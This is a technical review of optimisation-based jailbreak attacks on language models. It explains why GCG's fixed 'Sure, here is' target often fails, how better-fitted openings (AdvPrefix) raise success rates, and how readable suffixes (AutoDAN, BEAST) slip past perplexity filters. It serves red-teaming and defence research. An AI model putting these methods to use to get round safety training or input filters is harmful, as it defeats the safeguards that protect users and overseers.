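The breakdown appears to combine all four models, so many of the low-loss failures will come from a model such as Gemma-2, which readily gives the opening and then changes the subject. Lower loss could still help on an individual model, as it apparently did on Llama-2.

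This may be why the finding seems to conflict with Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison of search methods, where lower losses went with more harmful replies. The arithmetic of the loss may also explain the apparent conflict. Lowering the total from 5 to 0.7 makes the opening about 74 times as likely, so a better search can turn many refusals into attempts to answer. Lowering it from 0.7 to zero would only about double the probability of the opening. Once the loss is that low, success depends mainly on what the model writes after the opening.

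#### The prefilling test

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the failures occur only because GCG is a poor optimiser, in which case a better one would find suffixes that work. They prefilled the reply, meaning that they wrote its first words and let the model continue. The prefilled words were "Sure, here is" followed by the request. Because this opening is certain to appear, the loss is effectively zero, and no suffix could lower it further.

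Forcing replies to begin with the affirmative prefix necessarily eliminated outright refusals, but incomplete and unfaithful replies remained common. Most replies still failed, and the success rate was not significantly higher than GCG's. For example, an origami chatbot whose reply is made to begin with "Sure, here is how to fold a paper crane" could still change the subject. A stronger search for suffixes that produce the same opening would not solve that problem.

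Prefilling is an imperfect substitute for a successful suffix, however, because a suffix stays in the prompt while the model writes the rest of the reply. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined more than 1,000 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2. Many of them made prefilling attacks more successful than a meaningless filler suffix did. The prefill supplied the opening in both cases, so these suffixes must have changed what came after it.

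The study also blocked the flow of information from the suffix to the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply. Many attacks then failed, even when the opening was prefilled. A GCG suffix can therefore make both the opening and a harmful continuation more likely, which helps explain why the method works as often as it does. But the target loss does not measure the effect on the continuation, so when two suffixes make the opening equally likely, GCG does not favor the one that also makes the model more likely to answer.

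Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers have trained newer models to recover after a standard affirmative opening, by stopping or by making the rest of the reply harmless. They have no direct evidence about the training, but openings fitted to each model worked much better in their tests. Geisler and colleagues expect developers to prioritize blocking the familiar affirmative replies because so many attacks use them. If so, the prefix objective will become a worse guide to harmful replies as models adapt to it, and low success rates will be weaker evidence of whether a model can be attacked in other ways.

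### Consistent losses

Researchers who attack image classifiers met the same problem before GCG existed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. Nearly all the original evaluations had used attacks adapted to the defence, but Tramèr and colleagues found stronger attacks against all thirteen, using tools that were already well known.

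Tramèr and colleagues argue that an attack's loss should be consistent, meaning that a better value always gives a stronger attack. They maximise their losses, whereas suffix attacks minimise theirs. A loss can be hard to optimise and still be consistent. Inconsistency is a more serious fault, because even an optimiser guaranteed to find the best possible value may return an attack that fails. They list consistency as a theme in five of their thirteen case studies.

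One of the five shows how optimising the wrong loss well can make an attack weaker. The defence, called The Odds are Odd, adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the classifier's scores change too much. A standard attack makes the classifier as confident as possible in a wrong answer. That confidence is abnormally high and drops abnormally far when the noise is added, so the better the attack does on its own loss, the more likely the defence is to reject the image.

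Tramèr and colleagues kept the standard optimiser but changed the loss so that the attack aimed to match the classifier's scores for an ordinary image of another class, including an ordinary level of confidence. The defence was reported to detect 71.4% of attacks, but with the new loss it detected 17% in one configuration and 10% in another. When they also accounted for the noise during optimisation, the defence detected no attacks and the classifier was wrong every time. Accounting for the noise without changing the loss had not been enough.

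The affirmative-prefix objective fails both versions of the requirement. In the example with suffixes A and B, the suffix with the lower loss is the weaker attack. The prefilling test approximates the all-powerful optimiser because it guarantees the opening, and most of the replies still fail. Geisler and colleagues therefore call the objective inconsistent and warn that a low ASR under it may make a model look much more robust than it is.

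They also recorded the opposite mismatch, in which the attack improves while the target loss gets worse. In one attack on Llama-3-8B, they searched with a loss based on a judge's scores and also tracked the target loss. The target loss fell at first. After the greedy reply became harmful at step 17, the target loss rose while randomly sampled replies became more harmful. GCG with the usual objective would have scored those later suffixes as worse. This was a single attack, but it shows that a model can give harmful replies without the fixed opening ever becoming very likely.

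Strict consistency is hard to achieve in practice. Geisler and colleagues designed their replacement to approach the ideal objective as the number of sampled replies grows, but they use at most four replies per step to save time. They also weight each reply by how harmful it is compared with the others in the same small group. The same suffix can therefore get a different loss at a different step. They acknowledge that their loss is "not strictly consistent" either, but they found that it still tracked the attack's progress well.

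The same problems affect attacks published in 2026. Xiao and colleagues average the loss over all the requests in the training set, so the average can be low even when the first target token still has a high loss for a particular request. *TAO-Attack* reports that optimising for a fixed opening often leaves traces of refusal or produces text that only looks harmful. *ECHO* (2026) extends the criticism to objectives that suppress refusals or choose better openings, arguing that these also don't measure whether the reply is harmful.

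## Why a fixed opening is hard to reach

Many searches never reach a low target loss, and even a low loss does not guarantee a harmful reply. Zhu and colleagues take the many outright refusals in their GCG tests as a sign that the search did not lower the loss enough. The search may fall short because it has to choose among discrete tokens using rough estimates. The model may also be very unlikely to begin a reply with the target "Sure, here is".

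### Searching one token at a time

To compute a gradient, GCG represents each position in the suffix as a long list of numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary. The current token has a 1 and all the others have a 0. The gradient describes what would happen to the loss if a tiny part of that 1 moved to another token. For replacing token u with token v, this gives:

estimated change in loss = gradient entry for v − gradient entry for u

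Replacing token u with token v moves the whole 1 in the one-hot vector from u to v, so the estimate is exact only if the loss changes linearly between them. Computing the real loss for candidates corrects the error, but only for a small share of the possible changes. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses 512 candidates per step, less than 0.1% of the roughly 600,000 single-token changes that a 20-token suffix allows.

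Better gradients would probably not help much. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's gradient with a prediction based on the model's internal activations. The prediction doesn't have to be exact, because the attack still chooses among candidates by their true loss. A more basic limitation is that GCG changes only one token per step. Two changes that lower the loss together may each raise it alone. GCG can then reach the pair only through a worse suffix, which it accepts only if the batch contains nothing better.

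*Claudini* describes a case where GCG clearly missed good suffixes. The targets were ten random tokens and the suffixes had 15, so a suffix could include the whole target and get the model to repeat it. One of the AI agents noticed this and started its search from the target, reaching a loss of 0.04 on Qwen-2.5-7B, while ordinary GCG ended at 7.62. *Claudini* excludes this shortcut from its main comparison.

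Across five models, GCG's average loss on a target of ten random tokens was 4.43. Tuning its settings lowered this to 3.26, and the best agent-designed methods reached 1.85. Even if 4.43 is the total for all ten tokens, the target has only about a 1% chance of appearing. Random tokens are an unusually hard target, however, because none of them makes the next one more likely, whereas the later words in "Sure, here is" follow naturally from the first.

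### The cost of each extra token

Lengthening a fixed opening can reduce the number of suffixes that give it a probability of at least 50%, but never increase it. The probability of the first two tokens together is the first token's probability multiplied by the second's probability given the first, which is at most 1. A suffix that falls below 50% for the first token therefore also does so for the first two, and one that reaches 50% for the first may fall below it when the second is added. The same applies to every further token.

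Suppose a suffix makes the origami chatbot begin "Sure! Take a square sheet" 90% of the time. The suffix reaches the target "Sure" but not the target "Sure, here is". Longer targets also require a higher average probability per token. For the whole target to have a 50% chance, the geometric mean of its token probabilities must be about 84% for four tokens, 93% for ten and 97% for twenty. A universal suffix has to achieve this for many requests at once, each with its own target.

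Requiring some tokens in the opening rules out far more suffixes than requiring others. After "Sure, here", requiring "is" rules out few. The first token usually rules out the most, as in the token shift that Liao and Sun described, as did Zhou and colleagues.

Zhu and colleagues found that longer openings tended to produce more harmful continuations when prefilled, but also started with a higher loss. Zou and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they added the request to the opening to keep the chatbot on topic.

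Zhu and colleagues call the standard objective overconstrained, meaning that it is stricter than the outcome requires. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, likewise argue that searches get stuck because they aim for a single fixed target.

### "Here" instead of "Sure, here"

Llama-3 usually begins its replies with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". To test whether this matters, Zhu and colleagues removed "Sure" from the target and ran GCG again. For a request about folding a paper crane, the target would change from "Sure, here is how to fold a paper crane" to "Here is how to fold a paper crane".

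The new target consistently led to lower final losses, though part of the drop may come from the target being shorter, since a total loss then has fewer terms. Its effect on success is less certain. The paper's main text reports higher success rates, but according to the caption of the graph of individual runs, the rates stayed the same or improved slightly.

The earlier breakdown of failures would predict a small gain in success. With the standard opening, Llama-3 refused 46% of the time, and only 24% of its other replies were harmful. If a new opening eliminated every refusal but left that 24% unchanged, the success rate would rise from 13% to 24%. A larger gain would require an opening that also changes what the model writes after it.

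The test is therefore good evidence that "Sure" makes the search harder on Llama-3, the only model it covers, but weaker evidence that this is the main reason attacks on that model fail.

### A better search with the same loss

*Breadth Beats Depth* (September 2026) supports the opposite view, that the search is more of the problem. It kept the usual loss for each request and changed the search. Xiao and colleagues optimised universal suffixes on 20 HarmBench requests and tested them on 200, using the HarmBench judge.

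Ordinary GCG used its 500 steps in one run. The new method also used 500 steps, but it started with ten runs of 30 steps, then selected four of the resulting suffixes and continued each for 50 more. Success on other models was generally higher with several starting runs than with one, and often peaked at around ten.

The new method also ranked suffixes differently. It favoured suffixes with a low loss on many of the training requests, then combined the average loss over all requests with the average over the harder half. Under the usual average, a suffix can rank highly by doing extremely well on requests that were already easy. The table shows success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaged over three runs. In the two middle rows, the other selection used the ordinary average loss.

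| Search | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| One long GCG run | 43.7 |
| Short runs, new ranking only for choosing which to continue | 55.0 |
| Short runs, new ranking only for choosing the final suffix | 65.2 |
| Short runs, new ranking for both | 78.7 |

Also using the new ranking for the final choice raised success from 55.0% to 78.7%. Much of the gain therefore came from better selection. The ranking arguably changes the objective, although each request's loss stayed the same.

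The search time fell from 471 to 195 minutes. Average success on seven other models rose from 52.5% to 69.7%, although on Gemma-7B it rose only from 5.8% to 7.2%. When Xiao and colleagues optimised the suffixes on Yi-1.5-9B-Chat instead, success on that model rose from 70.5% to 81.0%. They label the standard deviations in the table of Yi results as placeholders, so it is hard to tell how reliable those results are.

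The experiment also made the target easier to reach than usual, because the prompt told the model to begin with the target opening. Llama-2 was a favourable choice too, since refusals caused most of GCG's failures on it in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

Xiao and colleagues also tested a GCG variant that drops some of the target's constraints. On Llama-2, this variant succeeded on 64.3% of requests with the ordinary search and 82.7% with the new search. Compared with using the ordinary search and the full target, relaxing the target alone added about 21 percentage points, the new search alone added 35, and the two together added 39. On Yi, relaxing the target added only one point.

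### One target token and a hand-written prompt

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) reached high success rates by optimising the probability of a single token, "Sure". Their search needs no gradients. It changes suffix tokens at random and keeps a change if "Sure" becomes more likely. At first sight, this strongly suggests that neither the standard opening nor a crude search hinders an attack much.

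However, much of the attack's success came from a hand-written prompt with elaborate instructions that discouraged refusals. Such a prompt can make the model more likely both to begin with "Sure" and to go on to answer, but the loss measures only the first effect. The attack also started from suffixes prepared for particular models and used a GPT-4 judge to determine when to stop, so success did not depend on a low loss alone.

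*Claudini* tested the same random search without these aids and with ten random tokens as the target. The search had an average loss of 12.33 and ranked 27th of 33 existing methods, while GCG ranked eighth. *Claudini* warns that a method can rank poorly on this task and still be a good jailbreak. Even so, the low rank suggests that the original attack's success owed little to the power of its search.

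Andriushchenko and colleagues tested suffixes of different lengths on Gemma-7B, with 1,000 search iterations. Both the probability of "Sure" and the success rate were highest at 25 tokens and were lower with longer suffixes. A longer suffix gives the attacker more freedom, so a perfect search should do at least as well with it. The researchers attribute the decline to the difficulty of the optimisation.

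The same experiment shows the limits of the target. Suffixes of 60 tokens had the lowest success rate, although another length gave "Sure" a lower probability. Even when a reply began with "Sure", the judge often found the rest harmless.

### Whether the loss or the search is the bottleneck

The right fix seems to depend on how the attack fails. If the model refuses from the first word, a better search and an easier opening can both help, which is probably why Xiao and colleagues gained so much on Llama-2. Making the opening more likely achieves little if the model already gives it and then changes the subject, as Zhu and colleagues' prefilling test showed.

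The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Xiao and colleagues optimised suffixes on Llama-2 and Yi, but not on Llama-3 or Gemma-2, where incomplete and unfaithful replies were more common. If the explanation is right, their search should help less on those models, especially Gemma-2.

The final loss and the chatbot's replies help testers identify why an attack fails, which they cannot determine from the success rate alone. A high loss with frequent refusals suggests that the search is weak or the opening is unsuitable. If the loss is low but the replies are evasive, the problem is more likely the objective.

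### Models that reason before they reply

Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, so the opening of the reply is no longer the first thing they generate. Write r for a reasoning text, q for the request and s for the suffix. The probability of the opening is then:

P(opening | q + s) = sum over every possible r of P(r | q + s) × P(opening | q + s, r)

If a model replies directly, a program can compute the probability of the opening in one run. If the model reasons before replying, the program would have to sum over every reasoning text the model might write. It could estimate this sum from samples, but it would need new samples for every candidate suffix, because the suffix also affects the reasoning.

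Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, considered targeting the answer infeasible. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason about safety and attacked it with GCG, placing the target where the reasoning should begin. In the paper crane example, the attack would try to make the model start its reasoning with "Sure, here is how to fold a paper crane".

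This disrupted the model's output. Sometimes the model wrote a harmful answer in place of its reasoning and then gave a safe final answer. Sometimes it produced the affirmative opening and immediately refused, and sometimes its reasoning never ended. Only 69% of replies contained the marker that ends the reasoning, compared with nearly 100% under PAIR, which rewords the request instead.

The attack failed on 93% of the replies with the marker and 84% of those without it. When a reply had the marker, Kim and colleagues judged only the text after it, so a harmful answer in the reasoning did not count as a success. They acknowledge that a better target or more computation could make the attack stronger. The low success rate may therefore be due more to where they placed the target than to the model's robustness.

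A target can also cover the reasoning stage. *Claudini* attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that reasons about whether a message is safe and then gives a verdict. The target was an output that skipped the reasoning and declared the message safe. The best existing search method succeeded on 48% of 40 harmful requests, and the best agent-designed method succeeded on 80%. Both used the same target, so the search was a bottleneck. But this target was the model's entire output, whereas a chatbot that skipped its reasoning would still have to write the harmful answer.

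*Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (2026) suggests that the opening of the final reply still matters. The study ran 1,800 tests on three frontier models, inserting text directly instead of searching for suffixes. Malicious reasoning alone succeeded almost 0% of the time. The same reasoning succeeded up to 99% of the time when combined with a simple compliant opening for the reply, although Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly immune. The tests don't measure how hard it is for a suffix to produce that opening.

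Evidence from transferred suffixes is also indirect. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimised GCG suffixes on Qwen3-4B and tried them on larger models. Depending on their type, the suffixes succeeded 24.4% or 29.6% of the time on Qwen3-235B, and 21.7% or 22.3% on its reasoning version. The study concludes that reasoning may add some robustness, but the search never ran on the reasoning model.

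The "Here" test and the search comparison on Llama-2 both used models that reply directly, so their results may not apply to models that reason before answering. No study appears to have measured how hard it is for a suffix to produce a fixed opening after a model has written its own reasoning. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) ran GCG on two reasoning models with targets of up to 3,000 tokens, but it aimed to make them reason for longer, not comply with harmful requests.

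## Why optimised suffixes look like gibberish

GCG's suffixes rarely resemble anything a person would type. They are strings of word fragments, stray punctuation and unrelated words. A developer can filter out such text, so an attack may fail even if the chatbot would have complied.

In *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the gibberish to the target. They argue that aiming for an exact opening such as "Sure, here is" forces attackers to choose between prompts that work and prompts that read naturally. Other attacks provide a test of this claim because they keep the affirmative prefix but change how the search picks tokens.

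### Perplexity

Researchers measure the oddness of a text by its perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text improbable. For a text with tokens x₁ … xₙ:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)])

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "fold a paper crane" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Their product is 0.004, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.004, or about 4. The perplexity would also be 4 if each token had been one of four equally likely options. If an unrelated token with a probability of one in a million replaced "crane", the perplexity would rise to 100.

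Perplexity reflects fluency, not meaning. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2, an older language model, assigns a perplexity of 137 to "This film is good" and 237 to "This film is bad", but 1,045 to "This film is goodd".

The score also depends on which model computes it and how much text it covers. A strange suffix scores higher alone than when a fluent request comes before it. Perplexities from different papers are therefore not comparable. Partly for this reason, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) proposes a perplexity based on how often short runs of tokens occur rather than on a large language model's predictions.

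### The loss ignores the suffix

The target loss and perplexity are both calculated from token log probabilities, but the target loss uses the tokens that open the reply, while a prompt's perplexity uses the tokens of the prompt. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) points out that nothing in GCG's loss constrains the fluency of the suffix. Replacing a word with a bracket therefore lowers the loss if it makes "Sure" even slightly more likely.

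Readable suffixes are also extremely rare. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so at most 20 tokens can each have a probability above 5%. If every token in a readable suffix had to exceed that threshold, there would be at most 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, readable suffixes of 20 tokens, out of roughly 10⁹⁰ in total. The threshold is too strict for ordinary writing, but even with 1,000 acceptable tokens at every position, only one suffix in 10³⁰ would qualify. A search that ignores readability will almost certainly produce gibberish, unless readable suffixes are vastly better at lowering the loss.

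Exchanging single tokens makes this worse, because a new word in the middle of a sentence often spoils the words after it as well. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper with the same lead author as *AdvPrefix*, gives this as a reason why optimising a fixed-length suffix often fails to produce readable text.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Some still had GCG's starting placeholder, a repeated punctuation mark, and these scored below 18 because repetition is easy to predict. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. GCG therefore starts from very predictable text and usually ends with text that is much harder to predict.

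### What happens as the search continues

Lian and colleagues ran GCG for 15, 30 or 60 seconds per AdvBench request on a single graphics processor, then repeated the test with a filter that rejected any prompt whose perplexity was more than five times the plain requests' average. Without a suffix, the requests succeeded 5% of the time on Vicuna 7B, 21% on Mistral 7B and 97% on Guanaco 7B.

| Model | Seconds | GCG success (%) | Average perplexity | Success with filter (%) |
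|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 15 | 43.9 | 753 | 1.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 30 | 61.2 | 3,742 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 60 | 73.7 | 6,573 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 15 | 18.7 | 616 | 4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 25.0 | 576 | 4.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 60 | 26.2 | 561 | 6.5 |
| Guanaco 7B | 15 | 99.2 | 373 | 31.5 |
| Guanaco 7B | 30 | 99.8 | 1,814 | 1.2 |
| Guanaco 7B | 60 | 99.8 | 4,732 | 0.0 |

On Vicuna, longer optimisation raised both the attack's success rate without the filter and its perplexity, so the filter blocked it. Guanaco answered nearly every plain request, so a suffix could barely raise the success rate. After 60 seconds of optimisation, the filter blocked every attack, and an attacker would have done far better to send the request without a suffix.

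Perplexity did not rise on Mistral, so longer searches don't always produce stranger text. GCG's success rate there was 26% after 60 seconds, barely above the 21% for plain requests, so the search may have stalled.

### Readable suffixes with the same target

AutoDAN keeps GCG's affirmative target but builds the suffix from left to right, one token at a time. (An unrelated attack that evolves hand-written prompts has the same name.) With q for the request, s for the suffix so far and v for a possible next token, AutoDAN scores each candidate by:

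score(v) = w × log P(affirmative prefix | q + s + v) + log P(v | q + s)

The first term rewards progress towards the target, the second rewards tokens to which the model assigns high probability at that point, and the weight w sets the balance between them. AutoDAN applies both terms twice, first with a gradient estimate to shortlist tokens and then with exact values to choose from the shortlist.

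The balance between the two terms depends on the preceding text. After the word "by", many continuations are readable and have similar probabilities, so the target largely determines which one is chosen. After "by inject", almost the only readable continuation is "ing", so the second term dominates.

Zhu and colleagues compared AutoDAN with ordinary GCG and with a version of GCG that adds a perplexity penalty when choosing among candidates. They optimised universal suffixes on 25 requests and tested them on 25 others. Their filter's threshold was low enough to flag 10% of ordinary user prompts.

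| Model | Attack | Suffix perplexity | Success (%) | Success with filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 287,884 | 96.4 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG with penalty | 1,143 | 86.9 | 21.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoDAN | 12 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| Guanaco-7B | GCG | 615,979 | 96.0 | 0.0 |
| Guanaco-7B | GCG with penalty | 287 | 87.2 | 69.6 |
| Guanaco-7B | AutoDAN | 42 | 89.3 | 89.3 |

Vicuna's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. A sequence of tokens drawn from it at random would typically have a perplexity above 32,000, because the model gives most tokens a probability well below 1/32,000. By this measure, GCG's suffixes are about as unnatural as random text.

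On Vicuna, the penalty alone cut perplexity by a factor of about 250, and AutoDAN cut it by almost another factor of 100. All three attacks had the same kind of target. The lower perplexity came with a drop in success from 96% to 88%, measured by refusal matching. Zhu and colleagues found that this measure overstated success on Vicuna by about 10%.

The difference between penalised GCG and AutoDAN probably comes partly from how tokens are shortlisted. GCG chooses its shortlist using the target's gradient alone, and Zhu and colleagues show that such a list can contain almost no readable tokens. In that case, a penalty applied afterwards can only favour the least strange tokens on the list.

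Readability even helped when the search used a single request. In that setting, AutoDAN's readable suffixes worked on 78% of the test requests on Vicuna, compared with 44% for GCG's gibberish. Gibberish may fit the request it was optimised on too closely to work on others.

BEAST, the attack introduced in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024), restricts the tokens differently, without a readability term. It samples several possible next tokens from the model's predictions of how the user's prompt would continue. It then keeps the partial suffixes that make the affirmative prefix most likely and extends those.

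Drawing more tokens at each step gives the search more choice but also lets in less likely tokens, so success rises and readability falls. Lian and colleagues found that BEAST's prompts on Vicuna also became stranger with time, with perplexity rising from 82 after 15 seconds to 157 after 60, though both figures are still far below GCG's.

BEAST succeeded on 89% of requests to Vicuna-7B within a minute, but only 9% of those to Llama-2-7B. The Vicuna figure is generous, because an attack counted as a success if any of five replies contained no refusal phrase. The Llama-2 result suggests that a suffix made of likely tokens is sometimes not enough to make a model that refuses firmly give the target opening, at least in a search this short.

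#### How much of the gibberish comes from the target

These results contradict the strong form of Lian and colleagues' claim, that an exact target forces a search to produce gibberish. Their attack, which targets meaning instead of wording, produces readable prompts, but it also discards improbable tokens as it builds the prompts, so their readability is not evidence about the target's effect.

A better test would change the objective without restricting the choice of tokens. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* comes close to this test. Its attack, ATLA, changes GCG's objective but still uses gradients to guide the search and doesn't constrain fluency. Its suffixes had somewhat lower perplexity than GCG's, apparently because they contained many formatting tokens, but they were still nonsensical.

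Most of the gibberish therefore comes from the unconstrained search. The objective contributes because it does not score the suffix itself, and probably also because a demanding target makes readable suffixes harder to find. If few suffixes of any kind can produce the target opening, even fewer readable ones can. An easier target should allow more readable suffixes, but none of these experiments varies the target alone and measures how many there are.

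### What perplexity filters catch and what they block

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two perplexity filters against GCG. One scores the whole prompt. The other scores ten tokens at a time, so a fluent request can't offset a strange suffix by lowering the average. They set each threshold at the highest score among the plain AdvBench requests, so a harmful request without a suffix always passed. On five small open models, at most 1% of GCG prompts got through either filter.

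The filters also blocked ordinary text. On a standard set of harmless instructions, the whole-prompt filter rejected 6% on average and the windowed filter 9%. When Vicuna computed the perplexity, the rates were 11% and 15%. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, a filter that blocked 6% of ordinary prompts would stop about 60 harmless ones for every attack it caught. Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to lose one in ten harmless prompts, and suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of discarding them.

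The errors affect some users more than others. Alon and Kamfonas scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts and found some with perplexities ten times higher than those of the attacks. These were often very short, or contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. GCG prompts are long because the suffix is added to a full request, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on length as well as perplexity. They report that this solved the false-alarm problem. The classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks in the test set, but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people.

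#### Attacks that anticipate the filter

Whether GCG can adapt to a filter is less settled. Jain and colleagues added a perplexity penalty to GCG's loss. Once almost all the prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, the attack worked about as well as using no suffix, and only 20% of prompts passed the windowed filter. Shorter suffixes of ten tokens did better, succeeding 52% of the time before filtering and passing the windowed filter 32% of the time. They concluded that the optimiser could not both keep perplexity low and break the model.

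Zhu and colleagues' penalised GCG did much better on Vicuna, with 87% success before filtering. The two teams used different versions of Vicuna, and Jain and colleagues optimised each suffix for two models at once, but neither paper establishes why the results differ.

Perplexity filters work less well against attacks that restrict their tokens from the start. AutoDAN's suffixes on Vicuna had a perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for ordinary prompts. A filter would have had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts to push AutoDAN's success rate below 60%. Filtering was partly effective against BEAST. After one minute of search, a filter set at the highest perplexity of any plain request cut BEAST's success rate on Vicuna from 89% to 70%. After two minutes, the success rate was 96% without the filter and still 70% with it.

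*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found the same divide in attacks on Google's models that hide instructions in data. Filtering worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produces readable text.

More recent work looks at how a prompt changes from token to token. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, note that fluent attacks can match the whole-prompt perplexity of ordinary text. Perplexity measured over shorter windows may still spike, but a single spike can also occur in a harmless prompt. They therefore track entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each next token. Their detector uses the system prompt as a baseline and adds up increases above it over the course of the user's message. An isolated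 jump soon fades from the total, so the detector flags sustained rises, which an optimised suffix can cause.

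## Looser and better-fitted target openings

AutoDAN and BEAST changed how a search builds the suffix but kept the same target. Other researchers have changed the target. Their attacks still try to make the reply begin in a particular way, but use an opening that suits the model better or a loss that constrains the opening less.

Zhu and colleagues designed AdvPrefix to fix the two faults they had found in "Sure, here is". It selects openings for each model and request, and a tester can use these openings in GCG or another attack without changing the search.

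### What makes a good opening

AdvPrefix looks for openings that usually lead to a complete answer and that the model is already fairly likely to produce.

To measure how often an opening leads to a complete answer, a tester would ideally use the suffix that will later produce that opening, but the search hasn't found it yet. Zhu and colleagues instead combine the request with a simple hand-written prompt, prefill the opening, sample 25 continuations and have a judge count the complete, on-topic answers. Across four models and 50 requests, success in this test correlated with success in real attacks. The results can still be misleading, because a suffix sometimes also changes what follows the opening.

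Measuring how likely an opening is takes only one run of the model, and the differences between openings can be enormous. *FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) reports that the probability of Llama-3-8B beginning its reply to a dangerous request with "Here" was about 4 in a million, compared with 8 in a quadrillion for "Sure". A target that starts with "Here" therefore begins the search with a loss about 20 lower on the first token alone.

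AdvPrefix combines the two measurements in one score. For an opening t, a request q and the starting suffix s₀:

score(t) = w × log(share of complete answers after t) + log P(t | q + s₀)

The weight w is needed because the two goals conflict. Longer openings are less probable, but a chatbot that has already written the first step of an answer is more likely to finish it than one that has written a single word. Here are three openings for the origami chatbot, with invented numbers:

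| Opening | Probability at the start | Complete answers after it |
|---|---|---|
| "Here" | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| "Here is how to fold a paper crane" | 1 in 100,000 | 40% |
| "Here is how to fold a paper crane: 1. Take a square sheet" | 1 in 100 million | 90% |

The shortest opening scores best with w = 1, the middle one with w = 5, and the longest with w = 10. Zhu and colleagues give completeness more weight and note that the right balance depends on the search, since a stronger search can reach openings that start out less likely.

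AdvPrefix gets its candidate openings by having models without effective refusal training answer the request. It then cuts these answers off at various lengths and discards duplicates and refusals.

### Aiming at several openings at once

A chatbot that always begins "Here is a guide" and one that always begins "Here is a comprehensive guide" may be equally easy to misuse, so a search has no reason to insist on either wording. AdvPrefix can therefore aim at a set of openings, t¹ to tᵏ:

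multi-prefix loss(s) = −log [P(t¹ | q + s) + … + P(tᵏ | q + s)]

If a suffix gives one target opening a probability of 30% and another 25%, the loss over both is −log 0.55, or 0.60. If only the first opening were a target, the loss would be 1.20.

The probabilities of the two openings have to be summed inside the logarithm. If the two separate losses were averaged instead, a low loss would require the chatbot to use both openings often. Their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%, so the lowest possible average is 0.69, with each opening at 50%. A suffix that made the chatbot use the first opening every time would do everything the tester wanted, and its multi-prefix loss would be zero, but its average loss would be infinite.

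This has the same form as the ideal objective, but with a handful of openings in place of every harmful reply. None of the openings may be the beginning of another, because a reply that started with the longer one would then count twice. Zhu and colleagues used four openings per request and computed all their probabilities in a single run of the model, which adds little computation.

### Results on four models

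The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded according to Zhu and colleagues' own judge, which rejects incomplete and off-topic replies. GCG ran for 1,000 steps on each of 50 requests. The "whole prompt" rows, for which GCG generated all 40 tokens of the prompt, cover only a single fitted opening.

| Model | What GCG optimised | "Sure, here is" | One fitted opening | Four fitted openings |
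|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20-token suffix | 13.0 | 24.0 | 26.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 40-token suffix | 26.1 | 38.6 | 37.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Whole prompt | 42.1 | 72.6 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 20-token suffix | 12.8 | 54.6 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 40-token suffix | 16.4 | 69.7 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Whole prompt | 14.1 | 79.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20-token suffix | 16.8 | 45.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40-token suffix | 16.5 | 53.5 | 61.0 |
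| Llama-3.1-8B | Whole prompt | 47.0 | 58.9 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20-token suffix | 11.2 | 42.0 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40-token suffix | 9.5 | 51.0 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Whole prompt | 7.4 | 51.2 | – |

The new openings raised success in every row. Zhu and colleagues' abstract highlights a rise from 14% to 80% on Llama-3, which they achieved by optimising the whole prompt. With ordinary 40-token suffixes, success rose from 16% to 70% on Llama-3 and from 10% to 53% on Gemma-2.

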